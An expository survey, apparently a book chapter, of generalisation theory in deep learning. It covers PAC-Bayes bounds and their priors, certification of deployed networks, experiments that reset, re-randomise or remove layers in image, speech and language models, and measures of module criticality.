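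Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the gap in this example is harmless, because the error on the altered sample is far above the true error, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out a true error far above the training error. If every classifier in the class has a low true error, that error can't exceed the training error by much, so no such counterexample is possible in that direction. The one-sided bound can therefore still hold here, but it doesn't explain generalisation, since this argument assumes that the classifiers generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails in a case of linear regression with a growing number of nearly useless features, even though learning still succeeds.

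Michael Gastpar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* that, for models flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every data distribution. For example, suppose that a network fits its training set perfectly in a two-class problem. Its answers might also be right on all other inputs, or the labels of those inputs might be random, with both classes equally likely. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is the same too. To be valid in the second case it must be near 50%, which makes it very loose in the first.

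For bounds that may also depend on the learning algorithm, Gastpar and colleagues proved that an algorithm that does well on certain distributions cannot have a bound that is tight on all of them. Neither result prevents a bound from being tight on photographs or text. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for every distribution but tight only where the prior fits. To explain deep learning, it needs to be tight only on the data that people use.

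### Whether anything can justify the prior

Ebtekar and colleagues go further and argue that no bound of this kind can justify its own prior. They start with a "no free lunch" theorem that follows from counting. If there are n possible inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions still fit the data. For any unseen input, equally many of these functions assign each label. Without a preference among the functions, the learner has no reason to predict one label over another.

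In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The training data show that 4, 8 and 11 are each mapped to themselves. The function f₁(x) = x fits, but so does

f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

which gives 9 instead of 0 for the input 0. The obvious defence of f₁ is that it belongs to a small class, the 361 linear functions a₁x + a₀. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Generalisation bounds based on the size of a class treat the two alike.

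PAC-Bayes bounds have the same symmetry. Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior doesn't change the KL divergence or the limit on the generalisation gap. The theorem would still hold if all the prior's mass were moved from ordinary functions to strange ones. Only the training error would show that the new prior was a bad choice for ordinary data.

Predicting which prior will suit the next problem is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it, so past success does not settle the matter. An appeal to simplicity does not settle it either, because any prior can count as a preference for short descriptions in some language. One can design a code in which a function with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

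Ebtekar and colleagues propose Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs higher prior weight and lets the programs use all the information the learner already has. They prove that a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. This guarantees that no realistic alternative would be much better, but not that the predictions will be accurate. The theorem applies to the logarithmic loss, not the number of mistakes, and no computer can carry out the method exactly.

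Wilson takes the opposite view of how much the existing bounds explain. He argues that deep learning works because it combines a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones, and that a polynomial can combine them too. Wilson fits the coefficients wⱼ of a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of the form Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers of x are penalised more. In tests on three problems of varying complexity, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training set size. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise exactly and still gave sensible curves for structured data.

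In response to the no-free-lunch theorem, Wilson argues that it averages equally over all possible datasets, whereas real datasets tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, as do the functions that neural networks prefer. Wilson cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues in which even networks designed for images have a useful bias on tabular data. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but ask what the complexity is relative to and why one should expect the pattern to continue.

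The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can use the empirical premise that real data are simple to explain why networks have generalised so far, just as they use measured facts elsewhere in science. The premise can't justify a prior to someone who accepts no assumptions about the next dataset, but the PAC-Bayes theorem's guarantee is valid without that justification.

Wilson's case is weaker on the details of the explanation. The paper cites Lotfi and colleagues' 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but that bound uses a prior trained on part of the data. Without CIFAR-10 data in the prior, their bounds were more than twice as high. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased towards simpler solutions. One proposed reason is that flat regions, where many weights can change without affecting the loss, take up a larger share of the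 weight space as networks grow.

### Which network the guarantee covers

Even a tight bound may not apply to the network in use, because the basic theorem covers a stochastic network and practitioners normally deploy one fixed set of weights.

For two classes, letting all the networks in the posterior vote removes the randomness, though the resulting classifier is still not the network that SGD produced. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the posterior's weight is on wrong networks, so the vote's true error is at most twice that of the stochastic network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% would become 32.2%.

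*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes how to extend the bound to the original weights using the margin, which is the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score. If the noise in the posterior is too small to overturn these margins, the noisy and original networks make the same predictions, so the bound also applies to the original network. However, using less noise increases the divergence, since reducing the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of ten multiplies the distance term in the Gaussian formula by a hundred.

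A "disintegrated" bound covers one network h drawn once from the posterior. It has a short proof. Weight each draw from Q by P(h)/Q(h), which turns an average over Q into an average over P, and apply Markov's inequality to the draw of the data and the network together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

kl( ê(h) ‖ e(h) ) ≤ ( log( Q(h)/P(h) ) + log(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The divergence has become the logarithm of the density ratio at the network actually drawn. For two Gaussians with the same variance, this logarithm averages KL(Q‖P) and has a standard deviation of √(2 KL(Q‖P)). If the divergence is 5,000 nats, the standard deviation is only 100, so the guarantee for a single draw costs little extra. (The version by Viallard and colleagues has a fixed penalty instead.)

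The guarantee also requires the rule that turns data into a posterior to be fixed in advance, whereas the ordinary theorem holds for all posteriors at once. Drawing twenty networks and keeping the best requires a union bound over the twenty. The drawn network still contains the posterior's noise, so its weights differ from those training produced.

Bazinet and colleagues certify the deployed network without changing it, using a second network, the surrogate, and a bound on how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. The deployed networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The resulting bounds hold with 99% probability.

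| Surrogate | Source of its own guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | test on the remaining examples | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Network trained on a few selected examples (Pick-To-Learn) | number of examples selected | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Compressed network | description length | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Stochastic network | PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |

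Existing bounds that apply directly to the deployed networks were far looser. One based on the size of the weights was above 10²¹% for CIFAR-10, and one based on dividing up the input space gave 90.6%, slightly above the error rate of random guessing.

The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 started from a network trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and its posterior moved only 1.6 nats from the prior. The surrogate's own bound was 14.0%, so about half of the final 28.1% bound comes from its disagreement with the deployed network. The best surrogate has no complexity penalty, because its guarantee comes from an ordinary test on examples outside the random subset. That surrogate therefore certifies the deployed network without identifying anything that makes the network generalise.

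Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to measure disagreement. With labels for those pictures, testing the deployed network on them directly would give a much tighter bound, roughly 6.5% instead of 17.4%. The surrogate method is useful when new pictures are easy to get but hard to label.

The disagreement limit can also be used to compare two models that are both too large to have useful bounds of their own. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models that classify product reviews, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and rounded their weights to 4 bits. For the best 4-bit version of each, they could guarantee that rounding raised the true error by at most about two percentage points.

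## What happens when trained layers are reset to their initial weights

A PAC-Bayes bound centred on the initial weights combines the movements of all the weights into one penalty, so it does not show which of those movements are needed for low error. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this by resetting one layer at a time of a trained network to its initial weights and measuring the error again.

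### Resetting one layer

Researchers saved each network's weights before training and after every pass through the data. After training, they reset one layer to its initial weights, left the other layers as they were, and measured the test error without retraining. The reset layer contains no information from the training data, so anything learned that the network still uses must be in the other layers.

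Re-randomisation instead replaces the trained layer's weights with a fresh draw from their initial distribution. The other layers did not train alongside these new weights. Comparing the two tests therefore shows whether the particular initial values matter or only their distribution.

A layer is ambient if its reset hardly changes the error, and critical if the reset ruins the network's performance. Zhang and colleagues set no numerical threshold because they found the contrast sharp enough without one. (Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), the journal version, has "robust" in place of "ambient".)

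### Fully connected networks

The simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and an output layer, and classified the ten MNIST digits. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting any one of the other layers had little effect. Giving any one layer new random weights instead reduced accuracy to chance.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. The average test error was 3.2% before any change. The table shows the average error after changing one layer, and the share of test pictures that keep their original label after the reset.

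| Layer | Error after reset | Labels unchanged by reset | Error after re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 57% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 92% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 96% | 89.7% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 97% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 96% | 90.2% |
| 6 (output) | 10.1% | 91% | 90.0% |

The pattern is the same, but the layers don't divide sharply into ambient and critical. Resetting the second layer or the output layer roughly triples the error. With the first layer reset, the networks still classify 57% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. A reset also changes the predicted probabilities more than the predicted labels. When the fourth layer is reset, 97% of the labels stay the same, but the average KL divergence between the original and new predictions is 0.31 nats.

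Resetting the fourth layer to its initial weights raises the error by 1.4 percentage points, whereas replacing its trained weights with a new draw from the same distribution raises it by 87 points. The other trained layers evidently still rely on the values this layer started with. This supports centring a prior over weights on the particular initial weights, w₀. It does not count against the prior over functions, because that prior involves drawing all the layers afresh and never combines trained layers with new random ones.

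Zhang and colleagues also varied the width of the layers. The wider the network, the less the error rose, on average, when they reset one layer other than the first. They saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, but it was weaker. CIFAR-10 has as many classes as MNIST and a similar number of training pictures, so they attribute the difference to the harder task. Their interpretation is that a large network trained on an easy task relies on only a few of its layers, while the others act much like fixed random transformations. (How far a layer has moved is not a reliable guide to whether it is critical.)

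### Convolutional and residual networks

VGG networks are stacks of convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, more of their layers were critical than in the MNIST network, but these were still the early layers, and resetting the deeper ones had little effect on performance.

ResNets behave differently. They consist of residual blocks, each of which takes an input x, computes g(x) with a few convolutional layers, and passes on the sum x + g(x). A skip connection carries x past the convolutional layers. The blocks are grouped into stages, and between stages the image's width and height halve while the number of channels doubles. The skip connection in the first block of each stage therefore has to transform x rather than copy it.

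In the ResNets, the critical layers were spread over all the stages rather than concentrated near the input. Within each stage, the pattern resembled that of a small VGG network. Zhang and colleagues reset each block in turn, except the first in each stage, and averaged the resulting errors. Resetting a block raised the error from 8.40% to an average of 9.77% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, and from 31.74% to an average of 32.42% for ResNet152 on ImageNet.

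The average can hide large differences between blocks. Resetting a block of ResNet50 raised the average error on ImageNet from 34.74% to 38.54%, but the standard deviation was 5.36 points, so some blocks mattered a lot. ResNet50 has 12 blocks of this kind, while ResNet152 has 46. Many blocks of the smaller ResNet18 also became sensitive to a reset on ImageNet, which again suggests that a layer is more likely to be ambient when the network is large for its task.

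Residual blocks that could be reset without much loss of accuracy could also be re-randomised, whereas the output layer could only be reset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that x dominates the sum x + g(x) in these blocks. Suppose x has length 10 and g(x) has length 1. Replacing g(x) with an unrelated vector of length 1 changes the sum by about √2, or 14% of its length. Without the skip connection, the same replacement would change the next layer's entire input.

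Skip connections do not always give this protection. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised single layers of a pre-trained ResNet34, its accuracy on ImageNet often fell almost to chance. In the same test, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, kept most of its accuracy for many of the layers tested.

### Resetting several layers at once

If each of ten layers survives a reset on its own, it does not follow that all ten can be reset together. Yet the joint result is the one that matters for a generalisation bound. Suppose that one can reset a share ρ of a network's W weights together, and that this raises the training error by at most ε. A bound based on counting parameters then has to count only the remaining weights:

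e(reset network) ≤ ê(trained network) + ε + B( (1 − ρ)W, m ),

where B is the penalty for that number of weights and m training examples. One has to choose the layers before seeing the data, or take a union bound over several guesses. Guessing is cheap, since allowing every possible subset of 50 layers adds only 50 log 2, or 35 nats. A PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred on w₀ does not even need a guess, because layers at their initial weights add nothing to the squared distance.

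Resetting several layers at once was much less successful than resetting one at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST. Its performance collapsed when they reset all the layers above the first together. Resetting two out of every three layers was slightly better. Resetting every other layer worked, so about half of the layers could go back to their initial weights at once.

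Counting parameters still doesn't give a useful bound, because the first layer of this network is critical and contains about 200,000 weights, more than three for every training picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that resets could improve some PAC-Bayes bounds, but they did not compute one.

ResNets on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. Resetting every block except the first in each stage did relatively little harm to ResNet18, where it affects only four blocks, but the deeper networks failed. They did better when the reset covered every second block, and ResNet152 tolerated resetting about half of its layers at once.

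A network can sometimes keep most of its accuracy when several blocks are re-randomised together. In an experiment on adversarial attacks, Zhang and colleagues used a network with four stages of four blocks each. For each prediction, they replaced the weights of one randomly chosen block in every stage with random ones. The network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

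### Freezing or removing the same layers

A joint reset might fail because the task needs all those layers, or because the layers adapted to one another during training. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which every block except the first in each stage stayed frozen at its initial weights. They also trained networks without those blocks. These are the test errors:

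| Data | Network | Normal training | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 8.53% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

(The figures in the last column are the same within each dataset because all three designs become the same small network once the blocks are gone.)

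On CIFAR-10, ResNet152 loses little accuracy when 46 of its 50 blocks are left untrained. It loses far more when the same blocks are trained normally and then reset to their initial weights. The task therefore does not require training those blocks, but when they are trained, the rest of the network comes to depend on some of the changes.

On CIFAR-10, removing the blocks works about as well as freezing them, which suggests that the task does not need the extra depth. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frozen random blocks help to maintain accuracy. This is true of the two deeper networks, where freezing the blocks gives an error more than five points lower than removing them. In ResNet50, freezing them gives a higher error than removing them.

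### Batch normalisation and weight decay

Zhang and colleagues left weight decay and batch normalisation, two standard training aids, out of their main experiments because both encourage the weights or the layers' outputs to change. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Leaving them out made the networks less accurate. For example, ResNet50's error rose from 5.0% to 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.0% to 34.8% on ImageNet.

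The contrast between ambient and critical layers remained clear with these aids. Oddly, though, in some ResNet50 networks with batch normalisation, resetting many of the layers to their weights from the end of the first pass through the data did more harm than resetting them to their initial weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training makes large changes at first and later brings the layers back into balance.

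### Speech recognition, robot control and fine-tuning

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021), Zhou, Guliani and colleagues ran both tests on Conformers, speech recognition networks that combine convolution with transformer attention. They trained models with 10, 31 and 119 million weights five times each on about 960 hours of speech. Models of every size had ambient layers, and the larger models had more.

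Unlike fully connected networks, Conformers had only slightly lower word error rates after resets than after re-randomisation, probably because they have skip connections. Their deeper layers were also more likely to be critical, so the early-layer pattern is not a general property of trained networks.

Batch normalisation made the Conformers less tolerant of both changes, and the effect was stronger than in the image networks. Group normalisation, which computes its averages within each example, preserved the ambient layers. The difference may be because batch normalisation usually uses averages saved during training when the network makes predictions, and these no longer match the output of a reset layer.

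Zhou and colleagues then used the distinction when adapting a speech model to new data. They randomly left out half of the weights in a few layers to save memory on users' devices. The word error rate was 6.6% when these were the four most ambient layers and 7.3% when they were the four most critical.

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, used layer resets to compare reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. The agents had learned to reach for a target with a simulated robot arm. Some had trained while the colours and textures of the scene changed at random, which makes the task harder. Dai and colleagues concluded that the agents trained with these random changes needed more of their networks' capacity to learn representations. Task difficulty has a similar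 effect in image classification.

Initialisation also affects which layers are critical. Matsoukas (2022) fine-tuned pre-trained image models on new datasets, then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning. In convolutional networks, the critical layers included the final classification layers. In vision transformers, they often appeared at the boundary between layers initialised with pre-trained weights and those that were not.

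### Mislabelled examples

The deeper layers of many image classifiers tolerate a reset, which might suggest that they mainly store exceptions. Some earlier researchers had argued that early layers learn general rules and the last few layers memorise hard examples. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by giving 10% of the training examples wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them.

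One study trained two ResNets and a vision transformer for 50 passes through data that included mislabelled examples, then reset individual layers or groups of layers to their weights from earlier passes. Resetting the final layers had little effect on how well the networks fitted the mislabelled examples. The layers that were critical for these examples were also critical for the correctly labelled ones, and their depth varied between networks. Although the networks had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before the 30th pass, resetting any single layer to its weights from before that point did not noticeably lower accuracy on those labels.

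A second experiment shows more directly that most individual layers are not needed for memorisation. Maini and colleagues reset one layer, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer using only the correctly labelled examples. For most layers of a nine-layer ResNet, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled examples their wrong labels. Retraining had not used those examples, so the other layers must have contained the information. Failure to recover the wrong labels would be weaker evidence that a layer is needed, because retraining might have found a different solution. When one layer of the MNIST network was retrained, for example, accuracy on the mislabelled examples rose above 70% and then ended below 10%.

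Memorisation was concentrated in individual units rather than whole layers. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important units for an example (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 units on average for mislabelled examples and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, and in both cases the units were scattered over many layers. Resetting a layer is therefore too coarse to separate what a network has memorised from the general patterns it has learned.

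### Resetting parts of language models

Developers rarely publish a large language model's initial weights, so few people can reset its layers to them. The initial weights are public for Pythia, a family of models made for research. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset and re-randomised single weight matrices in Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, with a skip connection around both.

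The unmodified model correctly predicted 47.7% of the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles. The table shows its average accuracy after one matrix was changed.

| Matrix | After reset | After re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, input | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Attention, output | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Feed-forward, first | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Feed-forward, second | 41.1% | 41.0% |

Mason-Williams and colleagues say that accuracy is typically preserved after a reset, which overstates the result, since changing a single matrix lowers accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points on average. Resetting to the original initial weights is at most about one point better than using fresh random ones. The particular draw therefore hardly matters here, although it was decisive in the fully connected MNIST networks, and the test gives no reason to prefer w₀ to another draw as the centre of a prior for this model.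 The averages also combine early and deeper layers, so they don't show whether the deeper ones are easier to reset.

### Removing layers from language models

Removing a layer tests something different from resetting it. When a layer is removed from a network with skip connections, its input passes on unchanged, so if accuracy holds up, the network did not need what the layer added. A reset tests only whether the network needs the layer's trained weights, since the layer still transforms its input. For example, the second layer of a plain network can be ambient even if the network relies on the layer's random transformation.

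Researchers have been removing layers for longer than they have been resetting them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that Veit and colleagues deleted layers from ResNets in 2016 with little loss in performance, but that convolutional networks without skip connections did not work with layers deleted. The same paper deleted single transformer layers and found that only the first was crucial. Bhojanapalli et al. (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that vision transformers still work after almost any single layer is removed, but that the later layers are still important for classification.

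Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied what the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute. They skipped one layer at a time, mostly on a small sample of school maths problems, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers or on the predictions for later tokens, but for the current token these layers were about as important as the early ones. They infer that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and does not compute intermediate results for other layers to use.

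They found no sign that harder problems used more layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested the same idea on models with up to 14 billion weights and found mixed evidence for it in pre-trained models. The evidence was clearer in models whose training was less constrained, which reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier.

Removing layers hurts a model more on some tasks than on others. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test but a larger one on mathematics. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) likewise reports that the middle layers are fairly uniform but not redundant, and that their order matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for other language tasks.

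Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether retraining can repair the damage caused by removing layers. They removed a quarter of the layers from models with a few billion weights, then trained the shortened models on answers written by the original models. A Llama model with 8 billion weights kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require writing out an answer, such as mathematics and programming.

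Retraining all the weights specifically for school maths problems recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The intact Llama model solved 79.3% of the problems, while the shortened one solved 0.9% before retraining and 51.5% at best afterwards. For a Qwen model, the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%.

Part of this loss is in basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama and gave it 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of each answer. Removing certain layers near the middle sharply reduced its accuracy, even though the model did not have to write out any reasoning. Removing some deeper layers had little effect on mathematics, programming or summarisation.

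## Whether distance from initialisation shows what each layer has learned

In the reset experiments, some layers could be returned to their initial weights and others could not. A single distance for the whole network does not show this difference. However, the weights are usually independent under the Gaussian prior and posterior, so the KL divergence is a sum over weights. This sum can be grouped by layer, and each layer can have its own noise level.

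### One penalty for each layer

Suppose that layer i has kᵢ weights. Its prior is a Gaussian centred on its initial weights with variance σᵢ². Its posterior is a Gaussian with variance sᵢ², whose centre lies at a distance rᵢ from the initial weights. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ rᵢ²/σᵢ² + kᵢ( sᵢ²/σᵢ² − 1 − log(sᵢ²/σᵢ²) ) ].

A layer adds nothing to the bound's KL term if rᵢ is zero and its noise matches the prior's. If the network works just as well with a layer reset to its initial weights, the posterior can be centred there instead of on the trained weights, however far training moved the layer.

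A layer that survives a reset may still tolerate less noise than the prior has, which would make the second part of its term large. Giving each layer its own prior variance solves this. The best choice is σᵢ² = sᵢ² + rᵢ²/kᵢ, which reduces the layer's term to

½ kᵢ log( 1 + rᵢ²/(kᵢsᵢ²) ).

This term is zero when rᵢ is zero, whatever the noise level, and never exceeds rᵢ²/(2sᵢ²). For a layer with 100,000 weights, a distance rᵢ of 2 and a noise standard deviation sᵢ of 0.02, the term is 4,766 nats. Moving the centre back to a tenth of that distance cuts the term to 50 nats, provided the layer still tolerates the same noise.

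As in Dziugaite and Roy's procedure, the prior variances come from a fixed grid, but now every layer needs its own union bound.

### Moving a layer part of the way back

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned this sum into a measure of how critical each layer is. They speak of modules, each of which is a single convolutional or fully connected layer in their experiments. For one layer at a time, they consider the points on the straight line between its initial and trained weights,

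w(α) = (1 − α) · (initial weights) + α · (trained weights),

and leave the other layers as trained. At α = 1 nothing has changed, and α = 0 is a full layer reset. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the training error rose steadily as α fell.

They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the layer at each point. If d is the layer's distance from initialisation, its criticality is

the smallest value of α²d²/s² for which the average training error is at most ε,

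where α and s can each be at most 1. The numerator is the squared distance that remains after moving back, and the denominator is the variance of the noise. Criticality is therefore low if the layer can go most of the way back, or if it tolerates a lot of noise along the line. A layer that survives a full reset with a little added noise has a criticality of exactly zero.

### Equal distances, unequal criticality

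A network with three weights can show that layers that move equally far from initialisation may differ in criticality. It computes the score v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) and outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. Half of the training examples have the input (1, 0) and the label "yes", and the other half have the input (0, 1) and the label "no". During training, the first layer moves from u = (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the second moves from v = 1 to v = 3. Both layers move a distance of 2, and the trained network classifies both inputs correctly.

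Resetting the second layer divides every score by three, which changes no answers. After the reset, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to v makes it negative less than 5% of the time, so the layer's criticality is zero when ε = 5%.

Resetting the first layer makes every score positive, so the network gets half of the examples wrong. Moving the layer halfway back brings u₂ to zero, where the slightest noise can change its sign. The ratio is smallest at α = 1, where the layer is not moved back. There, the layer tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.61, and its criticality is 4/0.37, or about 10.8.

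### The bound and its assumption

Chatterji and colleagues put the per-layer terms into the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stochastic network centred on the points w(αᵢ) satisfies

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( ( ¼ Σᵢ kᵢ log(1 + αᵢ²dᵢ²/(kᵢsᵢ²)) + log(m/δ) + C ) / (m − 1) ).

C accounts for the choice of prior variances. The paper gives C as a constant up to logarithmic factors, but the full formula includes a term of about log(7m) for each layer. With 50,000 examples, this is equivalent to about 26 nats of divergence per layer. Even a layer that returns fully to its initial weights adds this much, but a critical layer can add thousands of nats.

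The theorem covers a noisy network whose layers have moved back towards their initial weights. To extend it to the original network, Chatterji and colleagues assume that the original has a true error no higher than the average for these noisy networks. They conjecture that this holds for almost any realistic data and any network trained by a known gradient method. Under this assumption,

e(trained network) ≤ ε + √( ( ¼μ′ + log(m/δ) + C ) / (m − 1) ),

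where μ′ is the smallest sum of αᵢ²dᵢ²/sᵢ² that keeps the average training error at or below ε when all the layers move back and receive noise together.

In their experiments, they instead calculated each layer's criticality separately and added up the results, which is much easier. This sum can differ greatly from the one in the bound, which needs values of α that work for all layers at once. Layers that can be reset one at a time with little effect on performance have individual criticalities near zero, but resetting them together may still harm performance.

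The published sums are also too large for a useful guarantee. The lowest sum for a standard architecture on CIFAR-10 is 170,000, for ResNet34 with ε = 10%. Substituting this for μ′ gives an error limit of at least 0.10 + √(42,500/49,999), or 102%. The formula is therefore useful here only for ranking networks.

### How well criticality ranks architectures

Chatterji and colleagues compared nine networks: four ResNets, two VGG networks, a DenseNet (in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) and two fully connected networks. They ranked the networks by criticality and by generalisation gap, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of networks in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Criticality had a τ of 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the highest of any measure they tried.

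Nine networks make 36 pairs. The table shows how many of them each measure puts in the right order, counted from the published values.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of criticalities | 28 | 28 |
| Squared distance divided by noise variance, without moving back | 25 (one tie) | 22 |
| Squared distance from initialisation | 24 | 24 |
| Number of weights | 21 | 18 |

(For squared distance on CIFAR-10, the paper prints a τ of 0.38, but its published distances give 0.33.)

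Part of this success comes from easy comparisons, since 14 of the 36 pairs match a fully connected network with a convolutional one, and the fully connected networks have much larger gaps. Criticality and distance both order all 14 correctly. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality orders 14 of the 21 pairs correctly on each dataset, while distance orders only 10, about as many as guessing would. Moving layers back towards their initial weights therefore adds information that distance lacks, although seven networks are a small sample.

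Criticality also distinguished a ResNet18 trained on true labels, which had a generalisation gap of 4.6%, from one trained with 20% random labels, which had a gap of 35%. But it ranked four ResNet18s of increasing width in exactly the wrong order. As the layers widened, the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.3% to 2.9%, while the sum of criticalities rose from 100,000 to 670,000. Every other measure in the comparison also ranked these four networks in exactly the wrong order.

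### The last layers of networks trained on shuffled labels

Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, use the plain distance from initialisation and judge it more favourably. They trained networks with five fully connected layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 passes through the data. They varied the width of the hidden layers and the share of training labels they shuffled, and repeated each experiment three times on MNIST and six times on CIFAR-10.

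They define two quantities for each layer. Its utilisation is the Euclidean distance between its trained and initial weights. Its contribution is the change in some measurement of the network when the layer is reset:

contribution = (measurement after the reset) − (measurement before).

If the measurement is a loss, a positive contribution means training the layer helped, and a negative one means the network does better with the layer reset. For example, if resetting a layer raises the training loss from 0.01 to 0.50 but lowers the test loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the layer contributes +0.49 on the training data and −0.6 on the test data.

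The early layers contributed to the training loss even with few shuffled labels, but the deeper layers began to contribute only as the share of shuffled labels grew. Each layer's utilisation rose with the width of the network up to a peak and then fell. The peak came at a greater width when more labels were wrong. The generalisation gap, which Wang and Yang measure in loss, had a similar peak. In this pattern, known as double descent, the gap is largest for networks just big enough to fit their training data and shrinks for bigger ones.

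In the early layers, networks on one side of the peak followed a different curve of distance against gap from networks on the other. Towards the last layers the two curves merged, and a greater distance went with a larger gap on both sides. Wang and Yang conclude that the distance of the last layers is an easily computed indicator of overfitting. They show the relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient.

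They also found that deeper layers usually made the test loss worse, and suggest resetting the last few layers after training as a form of regularisation. This casts doubt on the assumption of Chatterji and colleagues that moving layers back towards their initial values does not improve the true error, but does not strictly contradict it, because a lower loss need not mean fewer mistakes. For example, if a reset raises the probability that a network gives the correct class from 0.0001 to 0.05, the logarithmic loss falls from 9.2 to 3.0, but the answer may still be wrong. The assumption looks least safe for networks that have memorised many wrong labels.

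The evidence that deeper layers store the noise comes only from plain fully connected networks. Maini and colleagues did not find the noise concentrated in the deeper layers of ResNets or a vision transformer.

### Comparing layers and comparing networks

Other experiments suggest that a layer's distance from initialisation is a poor guide to what it has learned. In an MNIST network with three hidden layers, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious correlation between how far a layer had moved and how much resetting it to its initial weights affected performance. This held for both the Euclidean distance, adjusted for the number of weights, and the largest change in any single weight. In a ResNet18, Chatterji and colleagues found that the operator norm of each layer's change, which is the most that the change can stretch any input, did not separate critical from ambient layers either.

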